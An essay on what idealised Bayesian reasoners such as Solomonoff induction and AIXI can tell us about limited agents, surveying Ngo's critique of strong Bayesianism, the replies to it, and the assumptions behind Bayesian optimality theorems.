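# What Bayesian models with unlimited computation can tell us about learning in limited agents

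## What an ideal Bayesian reasoner is, and what it leaves out

Bayesian epistemology is the study of how strongly a reasoner ought to believe something, and how new evidence ought to change that degree of belief. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on probability appeared in 1763. Its central concept is an ideal reasoner that considers every possibility, sees at once everything that follows from its beliefs, and thinks without using any time or other resources. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and AI researchers all work with this ideal, and they can prove results about it that nobody can prove about a person.

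The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* points out that every known thinking agent has a body, and so has finite memory, finite speed and senses that miss a good deal. Proofs about an ideal reasoner could still tell us something about such agents even though the ideal does not exist, since physicists learn a lot from frictionless planes, which do not exist either. But physicists then add friction back and see how much the answer changes, whereas philosophers who study ideal agents, on the encyclopedia's account, often treat the result for the ideal agent as final. Most of the dispute is about whether a theory of reasoning can be adjusted for the limits of real agents, and how much of the theory would remain.

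### A coin and a bet

A coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time, and you have no idea which. A Bayesian represents your uncertainty with *credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Here they are 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the biased one. These credences are your *prior*, and the two options are your *hypothesis space*, the set of possibilities to which you give any credence. You then toss the coin three times and get three heads.

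Most Bayesians take two rules as the core of the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. The first is that a reasoner's credences, or degrees of belief, must be probabilities, so none is negative and those for the competing possibilities sum to 1. The second is that the reasoner must *conditionalise* on new evidence, which means setting the credence in any possibility the evidence rules out to zero and multiplying the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again.

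Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for doing this. Multiply the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of what you saw if that hypothesis is true, then divide by the sum of those products. Three heads have a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 with the biased coin and only 0.5³ = 0.125 with the fair one, so

$$P(\text{biased} \mid \text{three heads}) = \frac{0.512 \times 0.5}{0.512 \times 0.5 + 0.125 \times 0.5} \approx 0.80$$

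This new figure is your *posterior*. The calculation is quicker with odds. Each head is 1.6 times as likely from the biased coin as from the fair one, so three heads turn even odds into roughly four to one in favor of the biased coin.

The ideal reasoner also chooses the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are for it, each weighted by its credence in that outcome. Suppose a bet costs £7 and pays £10 if the next toss is heads, and you value money in proportion to its amount. Before the three tosses, your credence in heads was 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8, so the bet was worth £6.50 and you should have declined it. Your credence is now about 0.74, so the bet is worth about £7.41 and you should accept it.

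If two people start from these hypotheses and priors, see these three heads and reach different posteriors, at least one of them has made an arithmetic mistake. They can reasonably disagree only about which hypotheses and priors to start from.

### What the ideal needs

The person tossing the coin has now learned to control it, so it always alternates between heads and tails. Your hypotheses are still "fair" and "80% heads". Each head-tail pair multiplies the odds on the biased coin by 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so after twenty tosses you are about 99% sure that the coin is fair. You will go on giving the next toss about an even chance of heads for ever, though a child watching would have spotted the pattern by the sixth or seventh toss. Your arithmetic is correct, but your hypotheses did not include the true explanation, and conditionalising can never raise the credence of a hypothesis that starts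 at zero.

The ideal reasoner escapes this because its hypothesis space is complete. For many purposes, it would be enough for the prior to give the process that produces the data some positive probability, however small. Game theorists call this weaker condition a *grain of truth*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents whose hypotheses have to cover themselves as well as their surroundings, and treats meeting it as a central and difficult problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why it is so difficult for real agents. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a detailed model of even one way the whole world might be. The paper adds that a small agent might manage to write down the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, but be unable to work out more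 than a fraction of what they imply.

An ideal Bayesian is *logically omniscient*: it knows every logical consequence of what it believes, without having to work it out. This follows from the rule that credences sum to 1. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so its credence is the sum over all of them, even if nobody has proved it yet. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which someone offers you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic you already accept, so by the rules of probability you should be sure of it, but you aren't. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a bet on the 50th digit of pi before anyone has calculated it. A sensible person might give each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1, whereas the ideal reasoner gives the correct digit a credence of 1.

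In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity implied an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, even though no new data had come in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the episode as a problem for conditionalisation, which allows credences to change only when evidence arrives and so leaves out learning by thinking. It is also hard to drop the assumption of logical omniscience and keep the rest of Bayesianism. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring object that some existing proposals just replace logical omniscience with another logical idealisation.

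There remains the price of thinking, which for the ideal is zero. A reasoner with credences about a mere 50 independent claims needs, in the general case, a number for every combination of true and false among them, which makes 2⁵⁰, or more than a quadrillion. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made a similar point about consistency. With 140 independent beliefs there are about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations to check, and by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figure an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years for the job. (The encyclopedia calls these combinations "pairs", but 140 beliefs make fewer than ten thousand pairs. The large number is 2¹⁴⁰.)

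A club chess player with ten minutes left on the clock violates every one of these assumptions when she chooses a move. She looks at four or five of the thirty or so legal moves and doesn't consider that giving up her queen might win. She assumes her opponent is either cautious or reckless, but neither describes him, because he is repeating a line he memorised last week. She knows the rules and the position, which together determine the result with best play, but she doesn't know what that result is. Calculating could bring her closer to the answer, but it would leave her less time for later moves. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force a draw. Two ideal Bayesians who cared only about the result would therefore agree a draw, or one would resign, before the first move.

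### The limiting case

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, described a reasoner that comes as close as possible to meeting all these conditions. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, each a guess at what is producing the data. Shorter programs get higher priors, with every extra binary digit of length halving the prior. To predict what comes next, the reasoner discards the programs whose output conflicts with the data so far and adds up the weights of the rest according to how each continues. Some programs can use randomness, so the method can also handle noisy data. This is called *Solomonoff induction*. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents it as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts with William of Occam's advice to favour the simple ones. Solomonoff induction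 handles the alternating coin easily, because "heads, then tails, and repeat" can be written as a very short program.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, combined this method of prediction with a rule for choosing actions, and called the resulting agent *AIXI*. At each step, AIXI considers every possible course of action up to some horizon, uses every surviving program to work out what observations and rewards would follow, and takes the first action of the course with the highest expected reward. The calculation is the same kind as in the £7 coin bet, but extended from two hypotheses to every program and from one bet to a lifetime of actions.

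No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI. Solomonoff's sum has infinitely many terms, and although a computer can approximate its value from below, there is no way to compute how close the approximation is. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that no computation even converges on the choices of AIXI in its standard form. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) names uncomputability as the model's major drawback. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could simulate. Since no computer can simulate AIXI, these worlds don't include any that contain AIXI itself.

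Researchers still study these ideal reasoners despite what they leave out. Mathematicians have proved strong guarantees for Solomonoff induction and more conditional ones for AIXI. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues rebuilt the theory so that the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. They propose the result as a possible gold standard for agents that interact with one another.

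### What people mean by "Bayesian"

People who call themselves Bayesians may be claiming different things. A statistician may mean only a set of tools, in which the user specifies the hypotheses, priors and data and a computer does the conditionalising. Here the idealisation does no harm and may be the whole attraction, since nobody wants software to reproduce a scientist's limits in memory and arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this point among the replies to critics of the ideal. A psychologist may mean a description of minds, for instance that the brain processes sensory signals by something close to Bayes' rule, and experiments can count against that description. A philosopher usually means a standard of rationality, the credences a reasoner ought to have whether or not anyone has them.

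Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. If Bayesian software forecasts elections well, that doesn't show that voters' brains use Bayes' rule. And if people failed every probability puzzle psychologists gave them, a defender of the Bayesian standard could answer that people reason badly.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist drew a related distinction in 2017, which *Against strong bayesianism* (Ngo, 2020) adopted. *Weak Bayesianism* is the view that Bayesian methods are very often the right tool in statistics and machine learning. *Strong Bayesianism* is the view that they are the one correct way to do science and to learn from experience in general. On the strong view, when another way of reasoning works, it works because of what is Bayesian in it. Nostalgebraist compares this to willow bark, which eases pain because of the aspirin in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky,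 an AI theorist whom nostalgebraist counts among the strong Bayesians, has written that whatever approximation reasoners use when they can't compute the ideal answer, "both its failures and successes will be explainable in terms of Bayesian probability theory".

This is a strong claim because it extends a theory of ideal reasoners to all other reasoners. You can hold that 0.80 is the only right answer about the coin and still doubt that the same theory explains how a chess player should spend her last ten minutes. Ngo objects to this extension, arguing that an ideal Bayesian does nothing we would recognise as thinking.

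### Judging a result and following a rule

Strong Bayesians answer the complaint that their ideal is impossible to follow by saying they meant it as a standard for judging results, not as a procedure to follow. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, explains the difference with a maze. Every maze with a way through has a shortest path, but a walker at a junction can't simply decide to take it. A walker with a poor memory can instead keep one hand, say the left, on the wall and go on walking, which works in any maze whose walls connect the start to the exit. If the maze's owner truthfully calls out that the next right turn lies on the shortest path, the walker may still do better to ignore this, because letting go of the wall even once can leave them circling a detached island of walls for ever.

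Yudkowsky uses the example to show that the shortest path is real and worth thinking about, since the gap between it and the walker's route shows room for improvement and might prompt someone to write a mapping app. Engineers likewise use the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine that no real one can outperform, to see where their own designs lose heat. But the maze also shows that a single move towards the ideal can be a mistake for someone whose other habits are not ideal, so knowing the ideal isn't enough to decide which rule to adopt.

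Philosophers draw a similar distinction between what ought to be the case and what somebody ought to do. It ought to be the case that your credences fit together as probabilities, but it doesn't follow that you ought to stop whatever you are doing to look for inconsistencies, especially ones you haven't noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats finding and fixing them as a separate question, partly one for psychologists.

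*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that the standard of maximising expected utility generally rules out calculating expected utilities as a way to choose. Suppose you can turn left, turn right, or sit down and calculate which turn has the higher expected utility before taking it. Calculating leads to one of the same two turns but takes time and effort, so taking one of them straight away must generally have higher expected utility. The textbook concludes that habits, plans and rules of thumb, which others have seen as rivals to maximising expected utility, may be efficient ways of doing it. That seems right as far as it goes, but an ideal agent knows which turn is better without calculating, whereas the rest of us would have to spend time and effort finding out.

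Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who objects that nobody could ever run a theorist's model. The theorist replies that the model is meant to help us understand something that also occurs in programs we can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but add that the feature that makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike what we wanted to understand. They think AIXI can teach us about the part of real reasoning that amounts to roughly Bayesian updating over a roughly adequate set of hypotheses, but not about the different kinds of problems that arise when an agent is smaller than its world.

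## The argument that the ideal misleads, and the replies

Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that a model nobody can run may be too different from what it was meant to explain. Ngo argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that the ideal Bayesian has this problem and shouldn't guide how we think about less capable reasoners, whether people or AI systems.

Ngo starts from the premise that we can learn about a process from an idealised version of it only if the two are the same kind of thing. An ideal Bayesian with a complete set of hypotheses gets its answers by working out the history of every possible universe. People and machines can't do this, so they must reason in some other way. Ngo concludes that, unless somebody shows otherwise, we shouldn't expect to learn much about their reasoning from theorems about the ideal. He also objects that the many good habits Bayesians recommend owe little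 to the mathematics, and that deriving them from it makes them look more objective than they are.

### Momentum or fitness

Ngo was already sceptical in September 2018, when, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality". He used it for an attitude he did not share but found common in the rationalist community, the online movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, which physicists define with a short equation and prove things about. Ngo expected it to be more like evolutionary fitness, which biologists can't do without but can't capture in a simple formula, because an animal's fitness depends on nearly everything about the animal and the place where it lives.

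People with the realist attitude find it natural to think that there is one ideal theory of decision, or that a given body of evidence supports one correct credence even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Ngo did not count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason he wouldn't call physics a simple theory of biology.

A reader called Villiam answered with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group insists that the planets must follow a simple rule, and guesses that they move in circles. The other says that nature is too messy for exact rules. The circles were wrong, but the people who eventually found the right curves were continuing the first group's search for a simple rule. Ngo replied that this was true of planets, and asked Villiam to imagine the same argument among sociologists studying happiness or investors trying to predict which start-ups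 will succeed. Neither Villiam nor Ngo had much evidence about whether intelligence is more like planetary motion or more like Ngo's examples. A commenter on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay about mathematical research on agents, later quoted the exchange.

Other readers thought the main question was how precise a theory of rationality must be to be useful. The wiki page reconstructs a case against such theories from a comment by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. The argument is that theories of rationality will always be imprecise, that it is hard to build anything two or more levels of abstraction above an imprecise theory, and that real AI systems would be at least that far above a theory of rationality. The page suggests that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on such theories, may have had a more modest goal and might be satisfied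 if a theory helped in the loose way that Bayesian justifications help in machine learning.

### A lookup table that never makes a mistake

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, known as Blockhead, that consists only of a gigantic table of inputs and replies. Ngo fills the table with the best possible action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe, so Blockhead behaves exactly like an ideal superintelligence for a million years. Nobody could build it, because even if it received only one yes-or-no signal each second, its first five minutes would need more than 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Ngo mainly rejects studying Blockhead to understand advanced AI because it does nothing like thinking.

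Block had made much the same point. Ngo criticised Block's arguments in the original version of his essay, which was called *Against bayesianism*. A commenter then pointed to a passage in which Block says that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation but only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. Ngo admitted the mistake and removed the criticism.

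Ngo makes the same objection to the ideal Bayesian. We have no high-level language that can describe every way the universe could be. To be sure that its hypotheses include the true one, the ideal Bayesian therefore has to run every possible computer program up to the moment of the latest evidence, as Solomonoff induction does. Ngo compares this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The perfect policy for any interesting environment is then a table too large to learn. He thinks such tables easily mislead researchers, because researchers can prove things about them and calculate them for tiny environments.

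One commenter disputed how the word "thinking" was used, because simulating future worlds certainly felt like thinking to the person doing it. I think the size of the problem matters more.

An ideal Bayesian with two hypotheses about a coin only needs to do a few multiplications, which anyone could do on paper. Ngo's description of simulating universes fits Solomonoff induction, so his objection is strongest for open-ended problems, which strong Bayesians also claim to cover. Blockhead would also have some use. Its complete table of answers wouldn't teach anyone how to reason, but anyone could use it to check an answer, although for most problems nobody has such a table.

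### When a limit is informative

Ngo wrote that we shouldn't expect to learn much about thinking from a different operation that happens to look the same "in the infinite limit". A commenter replied sarcastically that we should then also give up linear approximations, thermodynamics, statistics and big-O analysis, which ranks algorithms by how quickly their running time grows with input size. All of these use a limit to learn about something finite.

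Ngo said he had no general rule for telling useful abstractions from useless ones. He worried that when no abstraction has yet proved useful for a subject such as intelligence, people overrate the best mathematics they have, because proofs look like progress. Another commenter suggested that anyone who applies a limit in a new field should show that it works there.

A limit is informative about finite cases if it sets a bound on them, or if we know how quickly they approach it. Most of the examples in the thread meet at least one of these conditions, as does the shortest path through Yudkowsky's maze.

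| Idealisation | What we know about the finite case |
|---|---|
| A straight line in place of a curve | The error shrinks with the square of the distance. The line gives 1.01 for √1.02, and the error is at most 0.00005. |
| Exact numbers in place of a computer's rounded ones | In standard double precision, each basic operation is off by about one part in 10¹⁶ at most, though errors can build up. |
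| A gas with infinitely many molecules | Typical fluctuations are around 10% for 100 molecules and one part in 10¹¹ for 10²² molecules. |
| An infinitely large sample | A random poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. |
| The Carnot engine | No engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn more than 50% of its heat into work. |
| The shortest path through a maze | No walker can find a shorter one. |

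Big-O analysis doesn't pass the test by itself. It bounds running time up to a constant factor for large enough inputs, but doesn't specify the factor or how large the inputs must be. An algorithm that takes a billion steps per item has a better growth rate than one that takes n² steps for n items, but it is slower for any list of fewer than a billion items. A commenter gave the real example of matrix multiplication, where the algorithms with the best growth rates are impractical. Big-O is useful because the constants in everyday algorithms are usually modest, and Ngo remarked that this wasn't obvious in advance.

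The ideal Bayesian is a useful standard in small, closed problems. If you start with even odds on the two coins and see three heads, the answer is 0.80, and someone who says 0.95 can see how far off they are. Open-ended problems are harder to judge this way. An engineer can calculate the Carnot limit from two temperatures, but nobody can calculate what Solomonoff induction would predict, or even how close a given approximation is. Philosophers have formal measures of closeness to the ideal for simpler cases. Without similar measures for open-ended problems, the comparison with thermodynamics assumes that we can judge how close a learner is to the ideal, which is what it needs to show.

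### Alice tries to become more Bayesian

Much of *Against strong bayesianism* is a dialogue between Bob, a Bayesian, and Alice, who takes everything literally. Bob tells Alice that her beliefs will improve if she tries to be more like an ideal Bayesian. The ideal doesn't update on old evidence, having already drawn every conclusion from it, so Alice offers to ignore everything she has observed so far. The ideal considers every hypothesis, so she proposes to think up as many evil demons as she can. She also plans to calculate her credences to as many decimal places as possible, and to stop testing her ideas by making predictions, because an ideal Bayesian can update just as well after seeing the results.

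Bob talks her out of all this by appealing variously to her limited time, her biases and her common sense. His remaining advice is to keep updating, treat degrees of belief as probabilities, start from base rates (how common a thing is in general) and avoid mistakes in simple calculations. Alice points out that statisticians who aren't Bayesians care about base rates too. Bob evidently relies on something other than the ideal to tell which of its features are worth copying.

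A commenter thought that several of Bob's supposed concessions follow from Bayesianism. For instance, Alice has the sudden thought that the universe contains exactly a googolplex of atoms, and asks whether she should treat it as evidence, since a higher power might have planted it. The commenter would have her ask how much more likely she is to have the thought if it is true. The answer is presumably "hardly at all", so by Bayes' rule she should ignore it. This is a good reply about what Alice should conclude, but it doesn't address how many such thoughts are worth checking.

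Ngo still agrees that a subjective probability depends on your prior beliefs and your evidence, and that we should judge it with a *proper scoring rule*, under which you expect to score best by stating your real credence. He denies that these claims need support from proofs about unlimited reasoners, which he thinks give "an illusion of objectivity". As an example of explicit calculation going wrong, he recalls a post, which he could no longer find, whose author derived a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰ that AI would cause human extinction.

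To one commenter, this sounded like admitting that the theory keeps producing excellent tools while refusing to give it any credit. Ngo answered that the tools might not have come from the theory. People may have found them by other means and connected them to Bayes' rule later, and may be overlooking all the useless things that also follow from the theory. Another reader said that many philosophers with advanced degrees still think in terms of plain belief and disbelief, and that there was no better way to teach the alternative than through Bayes' theorem. That may be true, but it is a claim about teaching, which one could test in a classroom.

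Ngo told a commenter that he also meant his criticism to apply to AI safety researchers who use mathematical models of near-ideal reasoning to study, among other things, how machines could learn human preferences. He said a thorough version of this criticism would take much more effort than he had time for, and he did not attempt one in the thread.

### Laws, tools and a spelling checker

Yudkowsky had warned against Alice's reading in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. He presents Bayesian updating primarily as a fact about what is achievable, and only then as something to aim for. No other way of updating has a higher expected score, and this is true whether or not you know Bayes' rule. Suppose your credence that the coin is biased is 0.8, and you lose points equal to the square of the gap between the figure you state and the truth (1 if the coin is biased, 0 if not). If you state 0.8,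 your expected loss is 0.16. Stating 0.9 raises it to 0.17, and stating 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

However, you calculate that expectation from your own credences. If the coin really is biased, someone who rashly said 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 and you get 0.04. In *vae's Shortform*, a long summary of Yudkowsky's Bayesianism, the statistician vae makes the general point that having the best expected score under your own prior is not the same as being accurate about the world. So Yudkowsky's law can't show that your prior was a good one.

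Yudkowsky concedes that people misuse laws. He imagines a law-minded analyst who assumes that mortgage-backed securities behave independently because this makes the mathematics neater. The analyst then proves that the safest slice will almost never default, and brings down the firm. This is close to what Ngo means by an illusion of objectivity. Yudkowsky answers that some people need a lecture on the dangers of ideals and others need one on their uses.

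A commenter on Ngo's essay defended the ideal along similar lines. Writing the equations of thermodynamics on a car's engine casing won't improve the car, and studying optics won't sharpen your eyesight, but knowing some optics can sometimes help you work out that a line that looks bent is straight.

Another commenter described a large company's spelling and grammar checker. It combined a prior with evidence, but the code was scattered over many files and nobody there remembered that it worked this way. Bayes' rule would have given the two likelihoods the same exponent. Over the years, programmers had let the exponents vary and fitted them to data, and the two now differed. The commenter could see no good reason for this, looked into how the team had chosen the values, and found that some of the test data had leaked into the training data. Fixing the evaluation and setting the exponents equal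 improved performance "quite a bit". The commenter knew where to look because of the Bayesian interpretation, although any statistician would recognise leaked test data as a fault. The team also left the shared exponent at a value other than 1, so the repaired program still didn't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

However, a reader who had been a data journalist for ten years reported that explicit Bayesian reasoning was very rarely useful for finding out what had happened in a story, and that it wasn't the main method in forecasting or policy evaluation either. These are two people's recollections of different kinds of work. The spelling checker had a fixed list of words and plenty of data, whereas a journalist often doesn't know what the possibilities are.

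Vae contrasts Yudkowsky with the statistician Andrew Gelman on the strong Bayesian claim that other methods work because of what is Bayesian in them. The example is the *lasso*, a method that makes predictions more stable by shrinking the weights of many variables, often to zero. The lasso can be read as Bayesian inference with a particular prior, where its answer is the single most probable set of weights. Yudkowsky would use a reading of that kind to explain why the lasso works. Gelman, himself a leading Bayesian, thinks the reading sometimes helps and sometimes misleads. With many variables, the most probable point is usually a poor summary of a posterior, and some of what people like about the lasso comes from its reporting only that point.

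### Bayesian models as useful fictions

A commenter who studies how AI systems might fail in dealing with one another defended Bayesian models without claiming that anyone is nearly Bayesian. Economists and political scientists treat people as if they had definite preferences and credences because this helps explain their behaviour. For example, a manufacturer might offer an expensive warranty because a maker of shoddy goods couldn't afford to copy it. Game theorists call this *costly signalling*, and the commenter doubted that anyone could state such ideas crisply without a formal model of beliefs and preferences. Bayesian models might also have a practical use, since AI systems that could write down their preferences and priors as numbers might be able to calculate a fair bargain instead of fighting.

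Ngo accepted such models for very simple situations. In more complex ones, he thought most of the work lies in considering how the agents actually think. He objected even to the phrase "boundedly rational", and compared using it to studying infinitely large animals to understand "boundedly sized" ones. He also compared people who say they wouldn't know where to start without Bayesian tools to people who search for their keys under a streetlamp because that is where the light is.

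The commenter answered that the two of them would have to argue about particular applications, since judging Bayesianism as a whole would settle little. This seems right. An economist can check whether makers of reliable goods offer longer warranties without deciding how close their customers are to an ideal. Finding that these makers do offer longer warranties would support the model of warranties, but it would be a poor reason to trust a Bayesian model of how someone chooses what to think about.

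### A theorem for someone with an oracle

Nostalgebraist thought that distinguishing laws from tools did not resolve the main difficulty. Bayes' rule applies once somebody has listed the hypotheses and worked out the logical relations between them. In most real decisions nobody has done this, and doing it takes time and effort. Computer scientists sometimes prove what a program could do with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that instantly answers a kind of question the program couldn't answer for itself. In nostalgebraist's view, Bayesians who quote an optimality theorem to someone facing a real decision are relying on a result that assumes an oracle the person doesn't have.

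Suppose you think it 98% likely that California will be a US state in 2100, and on another day you give the same figure for the United States existing in 2100. The first claim can't be true without the second, so the second should get a higher figure unless you are certain that California would never leave. You knew how the two claims were related but didn't think of it. A defender of Bayesianism replied that you can treat noticing the relation as new evidence. You start with 98% for each claim, as if they were independent, then rule out the case in which California is a US state but the United States doesn't exist, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. The probability for California falls to 97.96%, and the probability for the United States rises to 99.96%.

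Nostalgebraist tried this on longer chains, in which each claim implies the next. If every claim starts at 70%, taking the implications into account raises the last one to 95% in a chain of three, 99% in a chain of five and 99.988% in a chain of ten, although nobody has learned anything new about the world. The defender answered that somebody must be choosing which implications to mention, and that a sensible prior would allow for a biased choice. This doesn't meet nostalgebraist's other objection, that the starting figures are only right if the claims are independent, which nobody who understands the claims ever believed.

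Another defender agreed that the theorems don't provide a strategy, but thought they could still be relevant, just as logicians learn from proofs about hypothetical oracles. The *complete class theorems* show, with some caveats, that any decision rule that isn't strictly worse than another behaves like a Bayesian rule with some prior. Game theorists who assume their players are Bayesian therefore leave out less than one might think.

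This defender also described uses that don't require you to know the right prior. If the evidence favours a theory by a thousand to one, for instance, people whose priors range from 10% to 90% should all end up above 99%. Bayes' rule can also help you notice mistakes, because a Bayesian never expects evidence to raise or lower a credence on average. Before the first toss, your credence that the coin is biased is 0.5. Heads would raise it to about 0.62 and tails would lower it to about 0.29, but heads is more likely, so the average is still 0.5. If you expect that reading a report will, on average, make you more confident of its conclusion, your present beliefs need re-examining.

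Nostalgebraist didn't deny that Bayesian results could be useful in such indirect ways, but said the same might be true of almost any mathematics, such as p-adic analysis, which uses an unusual definition of distance between numbers. The defender guessed that Bayesian thinking helps with 50–80% of nontrivial questions about what to believe, and that p-adic analysis helps with fewer.

In either case, the complete class theorems don't specify which prior someone making a decision should use or how to find it, so nostalgebraist's objection to using them as advice still stands.

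### Can anything beat the ideal?

Ngo complained in 2020 that nobody had put the Bayesian ideal in a form that evidence could refute. A commenter replied that one could refute it by outperforming it on a problem where we can work out what the ideal would do. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025) argues that statisticians already have methods that match or beat the Bayesian ones. If this is correct, the analogy between the Bayesian ideal and Carnot's engine fails, because nobody has built an engine that beats Carnot's.

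The author asks why anyone should care about *coherence*, which means having credences that obey the probability rules and change only by conditionalising. Coherence is brittle, because the theorems about it don't apply to a reasoner who is only almost coherent. The author cares more about whether a reasoner gets closer to the truth as data accumulate, and whether things to which it gives a 95% chance happen about 95% of the time. Suppose a program estimates the strength of gravity and reports ranges that it labels 95% certain, but in tests on simulated data, where the right answer is known, only 1% of its ranges contain that answer. An engineer would assume that the program had a bug, and wouldn't be reassured to hear that its credences were coherent.

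A Bayesian's 95% ranges are right 95% of the time on average over the values the prior treats as likely. If the prior is far off, the ranges can be wrong for a long time, and the Bayesian will go on expecting them to be right. *Frequentist* statisticians judge a method by how often it would give correct results over many uses, and they have methods that guarantee the stated success rate even for small samples and under weak assumptions. The essay also mentions ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data. No proper prior produces exactly the same estimates, although a very wide one comes close. Here the Bayesian account approximates the frequentist one.

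In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, the author explained that the criticism was aimed at the claim that Bayes is a necessary law of correct reasoning, not at its use as a tool. A defender gave the example of a coin that you know is unfair, without knowing which side it favours. A Bayesian gives tails a probability of 1/2, and the defender thought that frequentists had no answer. The author replied that frequentists can choose the guess whose worst possible error is smallest. If the true probability of tails could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst squared error of a guess c is the larger of c² and (1 − c)², which is smallest when c is 1/2.

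The defender also suggested that Bayesianism might be a special case of some truer law that includes what frequentists get right. This would preserve Yudkowsky's way of thinking about laws but give up the claim that Bayesian probability is the law.

Carnot's result is clear partly because everyone agrees on how to measure an engine's efficiency, whereas there are several ways to measure how well someone reasons. No method does better than the Bayesian one on average, when each possibility is weighted by the prior, but another method may be better if you want a guarantee that holds whichever possibility is true. The frequentist examples show that someone has to choose a standard before calling any method ideal, though they don't refute the Bayesian result about averages.

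### Ngo's later views

Ngo (2024) returned to the subject in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, this time drawing his main objections from the philosophy of science. He planned to follow them with some speculation about how to formalise an alternative.

In a comment under Altair's essay, probably in September or October 2025, Ngo wrote that his position had changed "dramatically over the last few years". He now held a view very close to the realism about rationality that he had criticised in 2018, though he said he would have to reread the old essay to know how close. He thought that we should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics, which is nearly the opposite of his reply to Villiam about the planets.

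This doesn't make Ngo a strong Bayesian. Someone in the discussion of the 2018 essay had compared realism about rationality to theism and Bayesianism to Christianity, and one can be a realist without being a Bayesian, just as one can be a theist without being a Christian. In his comment, Ngo looks forward to a broad "study of intelligent agency", with game theory as a central example. He seems to have come to believe that there is a deep theory of reasoning to find, while still doubting that Bayesians have found it.

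## What the optimality theorems prove and what they depend on

Ngo's complaint about an "illusion of objectivity" concerns theorems, so we can test it by looking at what each theorem assumes. In the best-known ones, someone fixes a list of possibilities, a way to score performance and usually a prior, then proves that no rival scores better than a Bayesian. Hardly anyone disputes the proofs, but people disagree about where the list, the score and the prior come from.

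### Bets, accuracy and error rates

Suppose your credence is 0.6 that a coin is biased and 0.6 that it is fair. If your credences set the prices you would pay for bets, you would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the coin is biased, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it is fair. A bookmaker can sell you both for £1.20, but only one will pay out, so you are certain to lose 20p. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one. Nobody can make a Dutch book against credences that obey the rules.

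The argument assumes that your credences determine the bets you would accept. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a poker player who bluffs is betting rationally without believing the hand is good. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that doesn't involve betting. One way to measure inaccuracy is to add up the squared gaps between each credence and the truth, which is 1 or 0. Credences of 0.6 in each of the two coins have a penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever coin it is, while credences of 0.5 in each have a penalty of 0.50. For any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that obey them and are more accurate in every possible case. This holds for a family of accuracy measures, but the argument requires you to accept one of them.

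Neither argument restricts which coherent credences you have. If someone is 99.9% sure for no reason that the coin is fair, the bookmaker still can't guarantee them a loss. Both arguments also assume logical omniscience. Someone who gives each possible 50th digit of pi a credence of 0.1 will pay 10p for a ticket on a wrong digit, which can't win. They would have to know all of mathematics to avoid every such bet.

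One of Bayesianism's defenders cited the complete class theorems to nostalgebraist. Abraham Wald proved the first of these around 1950. He assumed a list of possible states of the world, known chances of each observation in each state, and an agreed cost for each mistake. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If the list of states is finite and people may choose between rules at random, every admissible rule is best for some prior over the states.

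| Rule | Chance of error if the coin is fair | Chance of error if it is biased | Priors for "biased" that make the rule best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "fair" | 0 | 1 | Below 0.38 |
| Guess "biased" after heads, "fair" after tails | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| Always guess "biased" | 1 | 0 | Above 0.71 |
| Guess "fair" after heads, "biased" after tails | 0.5 | 0.8 | None |

Only the rule that reads the toss backwards is inadmissible. The two rules that ignore the toss are both admissible, and each is what a Bayesian with a strong enough prior would do. So a proof that a method is equivalent to a Bayesian one shows that it isn't needlessly bad, but not that it is good.

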